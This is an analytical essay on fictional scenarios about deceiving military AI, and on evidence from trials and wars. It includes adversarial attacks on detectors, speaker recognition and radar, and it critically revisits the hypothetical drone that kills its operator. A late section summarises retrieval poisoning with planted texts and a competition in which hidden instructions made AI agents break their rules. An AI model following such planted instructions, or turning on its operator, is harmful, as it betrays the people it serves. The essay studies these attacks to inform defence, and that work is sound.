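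Hamilton defended the example by saying, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible. He was partly right. Reasoning alone shows that a drone whose only objective is to destroy missile sites gains by removing anyone who stops it. Reasoning can't show that any Air Force drone has such an objective, could work out that its operator was the obstacle, or would be able to fire at that operator. Even a real simulation might have shown little, because programmers who reward only destroyed missile sites, give the operator a veto and list the operator among the possible targets have largely determined the outcome.

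The episode also drew attention away from a more relevant warning, since the drone in the widely repeated story had not been tricked. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton had cautioned in the same talk against relying too much on AI because it is so easy to trick and deceive.

### Long chains and many routes

Most plots are chains of events, and a chain is less probable than its weakest link. Consider a story with eight steps, each of which has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is

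0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

Each step is a good bet, but the odds against the story are about 5 to 1.

The probability given to each step must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If a forecaster instead puts each of the eight steps at 80 per cent by itself, the probability of all eight could be anything from zero to 80 per cent, depending on how the steps are related. The result is also very sensitive to the estimates. The story has a probability of 43 per cent if each conditional estimate is 90 per cent, and 6 per cent if each is 70 per cent. Without measurements, a sympathetic reader and a hostile one could easily differ by that much on every step.

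A low number for one story can also be misleading, because there are usually other ways to reach the same ending. Militants who want a convoy in a side street don't need a wagon of phones. They could stage a crash, burn tyres on the main road or feed false reports to an informant. Suppose there are twenty such routes, independent of each other, and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding this year. The probability that at least one succeeds is

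1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

An improbable story can therefore represent a fairly probable class of failures. If the Marines block the phone trick completely and change nothing else, the risk falls only from 33.2 to 31.9 per cent.

The routes may not be independent, however. They might all need an officer who accepts detours without looking. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the Marines have such an officer this year, and that each trick then has a 20 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now

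0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 0.10.

That is less than a third of the earlier figure, and the risk is much easier to reduce because training one officer blocks all twenty routes. This is a reason to look for the step in a scenario that many other plots would share. In the wagon story, that step is more likely to be accepting a route before seeing the street than anything to do with phones.

The number twenty is as invented as the 2 per cent. Nobody can list every way to fool a route planner, and an author can make the class look larger by subdividing it. A wagon pulled by a girl and a wagon pulled by a boy count as separate ways only if they share the original 2 per cent.

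### How a story changes its readers' estimates

People tend to judge an event more probable when a cause is added to its description. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested for this error, known as the *conjunction fallacy*, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The event and its cause together can't be more probable than the event alone, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of "B".

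In July 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates, along with those from two similar comparisons.

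| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

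Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to ask how probable a break in relations would be *if* Russia invaded. That probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of both events happening.

Motives have a similar effect, which matters for stories about deceivers. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked four possible findings from most to least probable. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and for half the students it included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, students ranked the version with the motive as more probable (2.90 against 3.17, where 1 is the most probable), although the version without it also covered any other reason he might have had.

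To check a story, an engineer needs to know what the deceiver wants, what it knows and what it would have to spend or risk, but each of these details can make the story seem more probable while actually making it less probable.

The Istanbul results don't prove that the forecasters made a mistake. Each saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. In that case the scenario improved their estimates. Another of the experiments is harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The same students answered both questions, and 65 per cent of them gave a higher figure for the smaller group.

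The error depends heavily on the wording. When the survey covered "100 adult males" and the question asked how many fell into each group, only 25 per cent of students made the error. When they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the figure fell to 11 per cent. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with that programme but less with the attempt to overturn the original findings. Whoever is right, planners could ask in how many of 100 such crossings the brigade would lose, and in how many of those it would lose because of decoys, instead of asking how probable the river story is.

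Even a scenario that doesn't explain why its outcome happens can make that outcome seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reports asking 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but no more likely to predict a better win-loss record.

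Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the participants knew the situation was hypothetical. This suggests that telling readers that no story in the book is a prediction, as Singer and Cole do in their preface, will not fully protect them from the stories' influence. But the effect was uneven even among these students, and an officer who knows a lot about route planners may be harder to influence than a student guessing about football.

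Considering several scenarios doesn't necessarily improve probability estimates. Econlib (2006) describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including its break-up. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. Someone who bet on those beliefs would pay $158 for a set of tickets certain to return only $100. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but it doesn't show which estimates the exercise had inflated most.

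In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out differently. An officer who is sure that software with three sensors can't be fooled may need a vivid story, but the same story might make a colleague who already worries about decoys worry too much.

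Training may help with both problems. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent. Collins considers the evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases generally weak, and counts this project as a rare exception.

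### Imagined failures in planning

The premortem is the best-studied way of using an imagined failure, but the 30 per cent improvement that Klein cites is weaker than it sounds. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington measured only how many reasons people gave, not whether the extra reasons were any good.

A later experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes, did look at quality. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead near a target, to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem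 teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the surprising risks that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

This experiment gives the most direct support of any here to the idea that imagining failure can help people find real weaknesses. It concerns a military system and has a real outcome to compare with. But it shows only that the teams produced better lists, and how much a better list reduces the chance of failure depends on what the managers do with it.

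Premortems also lower people's confidence in a plan. In a study by Veinott and colleagues, also in Collins's review, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that it had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Their confidence recovered the most once they had proposed solutions. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan to handle a security breach by having everyone change their email password. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

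Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The drop may well come from the tendency that Carroll observed, since imagining a failure makes it seem more likely. Project teams are often too optimistic, so a premortem will usually move their estimates in the right direction. But a staff that already expects to be deceived might reject good information after a premortem.

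According to *Problems with Premortems* (2021), the exercise reduces overconfidence but also leads people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill and effort. A cunning enemy is especially tempting to blame. A brigade's staff who imagined losing at the river could easily list ingenious decoys and never mention that nobody had planned to send a scout south. A control version with no deceiver would help correct for this.

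EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique as a best practice. This is useful evidence that engineers will do premortems, but weaker evidence that premortems work, because a review of past projects can't show how the same teams would have done without them.

None of these experiments tested FICINT. In a premortem, people invent many ways their own plan could fail, whereas a FICINT reader gets a finished story about one failure of someone else's plan. The effects might be quite different.

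A direct trial would be fairly cheap. One group of officers could read *Deficiency Agent*, another a two-page summary of the same facts, and a third something unrelated. All three groups would then direct convoys in a simulator with both real and fake traffic jams. If those who had read the story rejected more of both the real and the fake jams, it would have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the difference. If the summary worked as well as the story, the characters and the climax would have added nothing.

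### The influence of Ghost Fleet

Without such trials, supporters of FICINT often point to its influence. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, Singer and Cole have claimed that *Ghost Fleet* led to three government investigations into American military vulnerabilities, changes in training, testimony before Congress and a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships named after the book. The word "seducing" in the article's title suggests that the military has embraced FICINT without examining it carefully enough.

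Even if the authors' account is accurate, these effects differ in what they show about the novel. An investigation is a good response to a story, because investigators can find out whether the vulnerability exists. A shipbuilding programme needs evidence that the ships would work and that the threat is serious, which a novel does not contain. The name shows only that someone in the Pentagon liked the book, and the Navy might well have bought the ships anyway.

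Later events will not settle whether a scenario's warning was correct. If a novel prompts the military to fix a weakness and no attack follows, the repair may have deterred an attack, or none may have been planned. The intelligence scholar Michael Handel called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy, in which a warning that works can look unnecessary afterwards.

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, made a more basic objection to what he called generalising from fictional evidence. People who discuss the future of AI tend to bring up films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and reason from them as if they were historical cases, even though they know the films are invented. Yudkowsky argued that storytellers and forecasters have different requirements, so the events in a film are not even a biased sample of what might happen. A trick in a war novel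 works because the author wanted it to, so its success is not evidence that it would work in a real war.

The objection defeats any argument of the form "it happened in *Ghost Fleet*, so it will probably happen". It has less force against someone who uses a story to find a question and then answers it by other means. For example, an engineer who reads Liptak and then tests a route planner with fake phones bases their conclusions on the test.

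That is close to the usual defence of the method. Peter Schwartz, one of the best-known scenario planners in business, answers critics much as Kahn did, and adds that scenarios are meant to discipline the imagination and prepare people for surprise. Cole takes a similar position in an Army War College War Room podcast whose title describes fiction as a way to understand the future without predicting it. In an essay published by Queen's University, supporters of FICINT argue that technology now changes so fast that conventional forecasting often can't keep up.

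Rapid change is a reason to consider more possibilities, but it doesn't make any one story more reliable. If analysts can't forecast what a route planner will do in 2031, a novelist's assumptions about it are just as uncertain. The idea that scenarios prepare readers for surprises is a better argument for them, but it needs evidence too. Researchers could test it by measuring whether people who have read scenarios notice surprises sooner or respond to them better than people who haven't.

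Supporters of fictional scenarios don't always separate them from prediction. When Defense One (2026) announced a monthly column of short stories by Singer and Cole, it described their work as a fusion of narrative with "non-fiction research and forecasting". A reader could reasonably take that as a claim that the events in the stories are somewhat likely.

The Lowy Institute instead argues that fiction restores the emotions that policy papers leave out. In a real crisis, leaders fear looking weak and advisers protect their reputations, and both can push a group into action before anyone has tested its assumptions. A story lets readers feel that pressure and ask in advance who would have the authority, or the courage, to slow things down. This is probably what fiction does best, since readers can't learn from a table of detection rates why Jacobs taps the screen. But a vivid scene is also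 easy to imagine, and Carroll's students judged events to be more likely after imagining them. To keep readers from misjudging the odds, an author should state them separately or say that nobody knows them.

### Scenarios written by language models

Until recently, planners had a limited number of scenarios to read because each one took effort to write. A language model can now produce thousands in an afternoon, each with maps and a percentage. In the 2026 article that contains the Starfire story, Johnson uses the term *synthetic foresight* for imagined futures that a generative AI system produces and that can change how leaders see a threat. Johnson's main concern is that such systems blur the line between exploring what might happen and estimating what will. A story shown on a command screen beside "82 per cent" looks like a forecast, even if its designers didn't intend it as one.

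Johnson describes three ways in which this could make a nuclear crisis worse:

- **Extreme outcomes come to seem normal.** If a system keeps generating stories in which China answers American naval activity with nuclear weapons, planners may start to treat that response as standard, however implausible it is.
- **Ambiguous acts get a definite meaning.** After the American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts took this as a sign of restraint. Johnson suggests that a generative system might simply have labelled it aggression.
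- **The story changes events.** A generated warning can help to cause the crisis it describes, as with Starfire.

The psychological experiments give some support to the first of these, since imagining an outcome even once can raise people's expectations of it. Nobody in those experiments saw the same ending hundreds of times, so the effect of repetition on a planning staff is a guess. The Iranian example is also hypothetical. Johnson doesn't report testing a system on the facts, and a current model that also had the diplomatic context might well identify the restraint.

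Johnson also cites simulations in which language models playing national leaders repeatedly escalated, even when staying neutral would have been more sensible. One proposed reason is that scholars have written far more about how wars start than about crises that ended quietly, so the models have fewer peaceful examples to learn from. But in Wolfe's Arctic game, ChatGPT played a milder Russia than the experts expected, under instructions that penalised escalation. How much generated stories lean towards escalation evidently depends on the model and its instructions.

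People don't always defer to the machine, either. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations, which is the opposite of what the leaders do in the flash war. Johnson treats such delay as a danger of its own, because hesitation can do harm in a crisis.

Large numbers of generated stories can mislead even if the model has no lean towards war. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about a Taiwan crisis and 820 of them end in missile strikes. That 82 per cent describes how the model completes that prompt. A differently worded prompt might produce 40 per cent without changing the chance of a real strike. Because the stories all come from one model, they can share the same error, like the three sensors that a single good decoy can fool together. A second model may not help much if it learned from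 the same books and articles, and Johnson warns that agreement between AI systems may reflect conformity instead of independent confirmation.

A model is much better suited to finding ways an event could happen than to estimating how likely each one is. An engineer who has thought of one way to fool a route planner can ask a model for a hundred more, discard the impossible ones, and look for a step that the rest share. Johnson accepts that these systems could challenge a staff's assumptions by generating alternatives. For crises, he recommends borrowing techniques such as the diagnostic time-out, in which doctors stop to check their reasoning before acting. Admiral Lewis could have used a time-out to ask whether Starfire's figure of 82 per cent came from past crises or from counting scenarios it had generated itself.

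## Evidence from trials and from war

Unlike a story, a trial or a war can show that a real machine has a particular weakness. In the river story and in Phelps's story of the towed hulk, the deceiver makes the other side see something that isn't there (a *false positive*). Several published trials, including the best-known ones, test whether someone can stop a machine from seeing something that is there (a *false negative*). They are therefore less direct evidence for the kind of deception in the stories than they first appear, since a detector that misses half the launchers in a wood might still never mistake plywood for a launcher.

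### Hiding from a detector

US Marines once evaded a person detector by hiding in a cardboard box. The detector came from Squad X, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, described as an attempt to make artificial intelligence "a true partner" for troops (DARPA, 2019). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* takes its account of the trial from a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard about it from Phil Root of DARPA.

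For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the detector to provide its training data. On the seventh, they had to touch the robot without the system detecting them, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crossed under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind a stripped fir tree. The tricks fooled only the detector, and Root could hear the two Marines under the box giggling the whole way.

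Eight out of eight is a small sample. A detector that caught 31 per cent of such attempts would miss eight in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. The attempts also weren't independent, because two Marines shared a box. The story gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up without any tricks on the seventh day, so it's hard to say how much the tricks contributed.

Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even weaker guide to AI now. Engineers could probably have fixed the box problem by filming people in boxes. The result still matters because the Marines needed only a day to find something that six days of training data had left out.

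*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a more careful study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND in 2022, suggests that hiding from a machine is often harder than the Marines made it look. It examines how an army might hide a valuable object from an opponent that uses software to monitor cameras, radar and intercepted speech.

They first measured how much an attacker needs to know. A small image classifier labelled 73 per cent of clean pictures correctly. When the attackers had an exact copy of the classifier and could alter every pixel, its accuracy fell to 8 per cent. When they knew neither its design nor its training data and had to practise on a substitute, its accuracy still fell to 18 per cent. Keeping the classifier secret barely protected it, possibly because the pictures were so uniform that any two classifiers trained on them would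 be alike.

An army can't usually alter the pixels in an opponent's camera, so the team then printed adversarial patterns, attached them to a Jeep and drove it around a desert property while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models they were attacking. The patterns cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but outdoors they worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera couldn't resolve them from higher up.

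Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field. They add that even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would leave the vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. That calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. A pattern that fools a model in one frame will probably fool it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, so the gaps between sightings could be much longer. The altitude limit is the stronger argument against such patterns, but it applies less to the small drones over Ukraine, which often fly very low.

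A radar simulation gave a similar result. Placing a one-foot metal reflector on each vehicle cut a recogniser's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the team retrained the recogniser on vehicles with reflectors, the score rose to 56. A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, which might lead an analyst to send a camera to look.

For speech, the team attacked a program that identifies who is speaking, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared a carefully computed attack with some crude ones.

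| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by only a tenth did substantial damage, though a human listener wouldn't notice the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated method, which was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not programs that recognise speakers. The method also failed when the team sent the sound by radio.

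RAND found overall that attacks of this kind pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require too much knowledge and simpler tricks work better. The second reason isn't very reassuring, since a speaker-recognition program is still easy to defeat if an opponent can do it by slightly degrading the recording.

Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so the study doesn't contradict the river story. They expected a combination of different sensors to make deception harder, though one accident is a reason for caution. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded her previous positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The case shows that several sensors can fail together, or that software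 can fail to use what they detect, even when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

Both the attacks and the defences have changed since the early experiments. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes a plastic turtle that a recogniser labelled "rifle" from every angle. The same researchers fooled a Google image service, which Google later updated so that their pictures no longer worked. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent slightly altered the lane markings on a road, causing a Tesla to steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. Because this was a physical attack on a commercial product, it is better evidence of a practical weakness than most laboratory results. By 2021 a new method could fool speaker-recognition programs with sound played through the air in 70 to 100 per cent of attempts. It required no knowledge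 of the programs' design, but it worked only in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks might be approaching practical use.

### A program that looked for feints

In one early trial, a DARPA program called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) did slightly better than people at noticing deception. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments with the program, which predicted what an enemy would do next. One part of it looked for deception by comparing what the enemy would have to give up to attempt a trick with what it would gain if the trick worked.

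The experimenters ran simulated city battles. Five experienced wargamers played insurgents and could move their twenty teams as they liked. An opposing commander led infantry and armoured vehicles, with advice from either RAID or a staff of four experts. Each commander fought the same battle twice, several days apart, once with each kind of advice. The insurgent players didn't know which kind the commander had and said afterwards that they couldn't tell.

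The insurgents attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the human staff identified three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledge isn't statistically significant. If two equally good observers each watched nine feints and caught them at the average rate in this trial, one chosen in advance would beat the other about 40 per cent of the time by luck alone. Ownby and Kott also give no count of false alarms, which matters because a program that labelled every movement a feint would have caught all nine but been useless.

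RAID's other results were better. Its errors in predicting where enemy teams would go were on average half the size of the staff's, and its side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of those scores at 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent researchers usually require.

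The experiment was also unusually easy because both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit at all times, as in chess. The insurgents could hide their intentions but not their forces, and there were no decoys, so the 2005 result provides little evidence about decoys such as plywood launchers. The planners intended to cut initial knowledge of the enemy's forces to about a quarter in the second phase.

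The experimenters told some insurgent teams to act out emotions, and RAID learned to detect these emotions 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the human staff. In one battle it labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly". The commander did not reinforce the flank and pressed on, and the team never attacked. RAID succeeded here, but an insurgent leader who knew about the label could have exploited it by ordering a good team to act timid until the commander had gone past.

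Computers and software have improved greatly since 2005, so a current system might do much better. A repeat of the trial would need hidden forces, a few hundred feints and a record of false alarms. It would also need players who had time to study the program, because the insurgents in the original trial weren't trying to deceive RAID specifically.

### Decoys over Kosovo

The air war over Kosovo in 1999 shows how hard it can be to count deceptions even after a war. For 78 days, NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav forces, which hid among trees and in villages and put out decoys. No AI system chose the targets, so any decoys that worked deceived the pilots, many of whom flew at about 15,000 feet, and the analysts who planned the attacks. A pilot who flew there recalls in NDU Press (2019) that the number of decoys grew as the war went on.

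Afterwards nobody could agree on what NATO had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the rival counts:

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

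Newsweek obtained a draft by a team that had searched Kosovo for wreckage. The draft listed 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 NATO had confirmed, according to Dejevsky's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (2000). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) replies that the team was there to study how well the weapons had worked, not to count hits, and that it arrived weeks after the Serbs had left with anything they could repair. The team did find 26 wrecks in the tank category, but 12 of them were self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air.

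Neither side of this argument is neutral. Rebecca Grant, who wrote *True Blue*, had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the war. The Serbian general who admitted to losing only 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft. The physical evidence is mixed. Grant reports that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks, but the search team found no drag marks to suggest that wrecks had been hauled away. Yugoslavia declared 1,016 battle tanks under an arms-control agreement at the start of 2000, only nine fewer than a year earlier, but it could have falsified that figure to hide its losses.

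NATO counted few strikes on decoys. Grant reports that 25 of 1,102 confirmed strikes hit decoys, or about 2 per cent. For tanks and self-propelled guns, The Independent breaks down NATO's 181 reported strikes into 93 confirmed hits, 19 duplicates, 60 that nobody could confirm and nine on decoys (5 per cent). The Times of London, by contrast, said in a headline that NATO had dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers.

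The 5 per cent counts only decoys that somebody recognised afterwards. If all 60 of the unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38 per cent. Some of those bombs surely missed, or hit real vehicles that the Serbs later removed, so 38 per cent overcounts the decoys in that group. But some of the confirmed hits could have been decoys as well. NATO required a second source for each hit, such as cockpit video, but a good imitation tank being destroyed looks much like a real one on video, so the better a decoy was, the less likely it was to be counted as a decoy.

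Military surveillance has improved greatly since 1999, and software now searches images that no analyst would have time to look at. This removes some of the pilots' difficulties but doesn't solve the problem of counting, because an army's records of confirmed hits may include decoys mistaken for tanks. A recogniser trained on those records may learn to identify the most convincing decoys as tanks.

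### Loudspeakers, drones and false routines in Ukraine

In 2025, Ryan and P. W. Singer described more recent cases from Ukraine. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded voices and make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked a different position with drones overhead, and the Ukrainians took the trench without sending a soldier across the line. The loudspeakers may have helped, but the Russians had never faced such an attack, and surprise at the robots could have been enough.

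Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale, launching dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences. A crew that knows half the objects on its radar are fake, but can't tell which half, has to shoot at all of them or let some armed drones through.

Ukraine's 2024 Kursk offensive relied on a false explanation for real troop movements. Ukraine moved a large force into its Sumy region, apparently to defend it against a Russian attack, and then sent the troops across the border into Russia. Russian sensors could have recorded every vehicle correctly without revealing the force's purpose. Kyiv had also encouraged the belief that it was too weak for a large offensive. Defense One's *Ukraine and the future of deception in war* notes that Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 after travelling there in ordinary-looking cargo trucks.

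Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive failed to surprise the Russians. They learned roughly where and when to expect it from leaked documents, public statements and intercepted communications, and placed their forces accordingly. Leaving this case out of a list of Ukrainian deceptions would make deception look more reliable than it is.

In these accounts, the people deceived were commanders, guards and air-defence crews. Both armies use AI to analyse intelligence, so some of the false signals probably passed through software, but there is no public record of how the software processed them. The war is therefore good evidence that deception still works on a battlefield full of sensors, but much weaker evidence that AI has made deception easier or harder.

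### China's training against AI

The closest real event to the river story is an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, from November 2025, describes how the Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery in waves and seemed to have destroyed it. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the battle and announced that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units and troops. Blue, using its sensors and AI-assisted targeting, had aimed at the decoys, and firing at them had revealed where its own guns were.

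The decoys deceived both the machine and the people who used it, and the plot is almost the one that Phelps and Pikner imagined. But the description omits most of the details an engineer would want, including how many decoys there were, how many the software labelled as guns and with what confidence, and whether Blue's officers checked any of its choices. Controllers decide who has died in an exercise, and the Chinese military has an interest in publicising a clever commander. The trap might well have caught a Blue Force that had no AI, only binoculars and radar, since artillery crews fired at dummy guns long before they had software to help them.

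The exercise is part of a broader effort that the Chinese military calls "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 its newspaper, PLA Daily, recommended attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Attacks on data include feeding in junk and corrupted examples, or giving a vehicle coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's heat, radar echo and engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak points or make it search fruitlessly. Attacks on computing power range from firing missiles at data centres to creating enough electronic noise to keep the computers busy. Chinese companies already sell some of the equipment, such as full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

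The Chinese military also expects opponents to deceive its own machines. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 examines how an underwater drone could ignore acoustic decoys when it attacks a ship. PLA Daily has warned that commanders may become dependent on technology, and has proposed war games in which officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice from a machine. Instructors would examine when and why officers rejected wrong recommendations.

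All this is good evidence of what Chinese planners think is worth practising, but not that the methods work against American or European systems, which the planners usually can't test. Officers in such a drill know that some of the targets are fake and may reject correct warnings as a result, so the instructors would also need to count those rejections.

### Planted text and language models

The trials described so far did not test the language models that now help run some decision-support systems. Such a system often searches a large store of documents for the few that best match a question, and the model writes its answer from those. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five false texts for each target question in stores of millions of documents. The models gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time.

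Five planted documents among millions could mislead the model because the search normally passed it only five documents, and the planted ones could crowd out all the true ones. A staff officer who read only the same five reports might have given the same wrong answer. The weakness was at least as much in the search as in the model. The attackers also needed to know the question in advance, which is easier for "where are the enemy's launchers?" than for most questions a headquarters asks.

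A larger experiment in 2025 tested AI agents, which use tools and take actions as well as answering questions. Andy Zou and colleagues invited the public to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic situations, either by writing to the agents directly or by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts, about 3 per cent, caused an agent to break its rules. Hidden instructions succeeded several times as often as direct requests. Attackers can try again after failing, and almost every agent broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

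Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool in that competition. This counts against the assumption that deception is a problem only for primitive machines, although developers have released several generations of models since then. A hidden instruction also differs from a false report. A model can learn to ignore commands in a document, but it can't ignore every factual claim in it and still be useful to an intelligence officer. A closer test of the stories would give a model and experienced officers the same mixture of true and planted battlefield reports and compare their mistakes.

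### Why so few cases become public

Ryan and Singer note that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine examine deception. One reason is that a trick that worked once may work again if the victim never learns of it, so deceivers have good reason to keep quiet. American doctrine limits knowledge of a deception plan to the people who need it. Secrecy is especially important for tricks against software. Zhang and colleagues point out that defenders who discover an attack on a model can easily retrain the model against it, so an attacker who publishes a success may lose the method.

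Victims may not know that they were deceived. When an attack hides a vehicle from detection software, the software raises no alarm that someone could investigate. A bombed decoy leaves wreckage, but the side that bombed it may be unable to reach the site, and officers who do find out may prefer not to disclose that they used a missile on a decoy.

Failed deceptions are even easier to miss. When nobody shoots at a decoy, its owner can't tell whether the enemy saw through it or never saw it at all. An enemy that did see through it often has good reason to say nothing and let the owner keep building decoys. Recognition systems also don't usually generate a report when they correctly ignore a wooden tank.

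Academic research has a different bias, because a demonstration that fools a famous system attracts attention, while a failed one may never be published. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but couldn't reproduce others, and suspected that some results were cherry-picked.

These habits of disclosure can badly distort the record. Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions against AI systems and 30 succeed, a true success rate of 30 per cent. If one success in ten becomes public but only one failure in fifty, the public will hear of about 3 successes and 1.4 failures, an apparent success rate of 68 per cent. If instead one success in fifty and one failure in ten become public, the public will hear of about 0.6 successes and 7 failures, an apparent rate of 8 per cent.

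Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so even a long list of famous cases can't show how often deception works. Organisers of trials can measure this if they decide beforehand how many decoys and how many real targets to set out, and publish the result for every one.

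## Invented situations as tests of AI models

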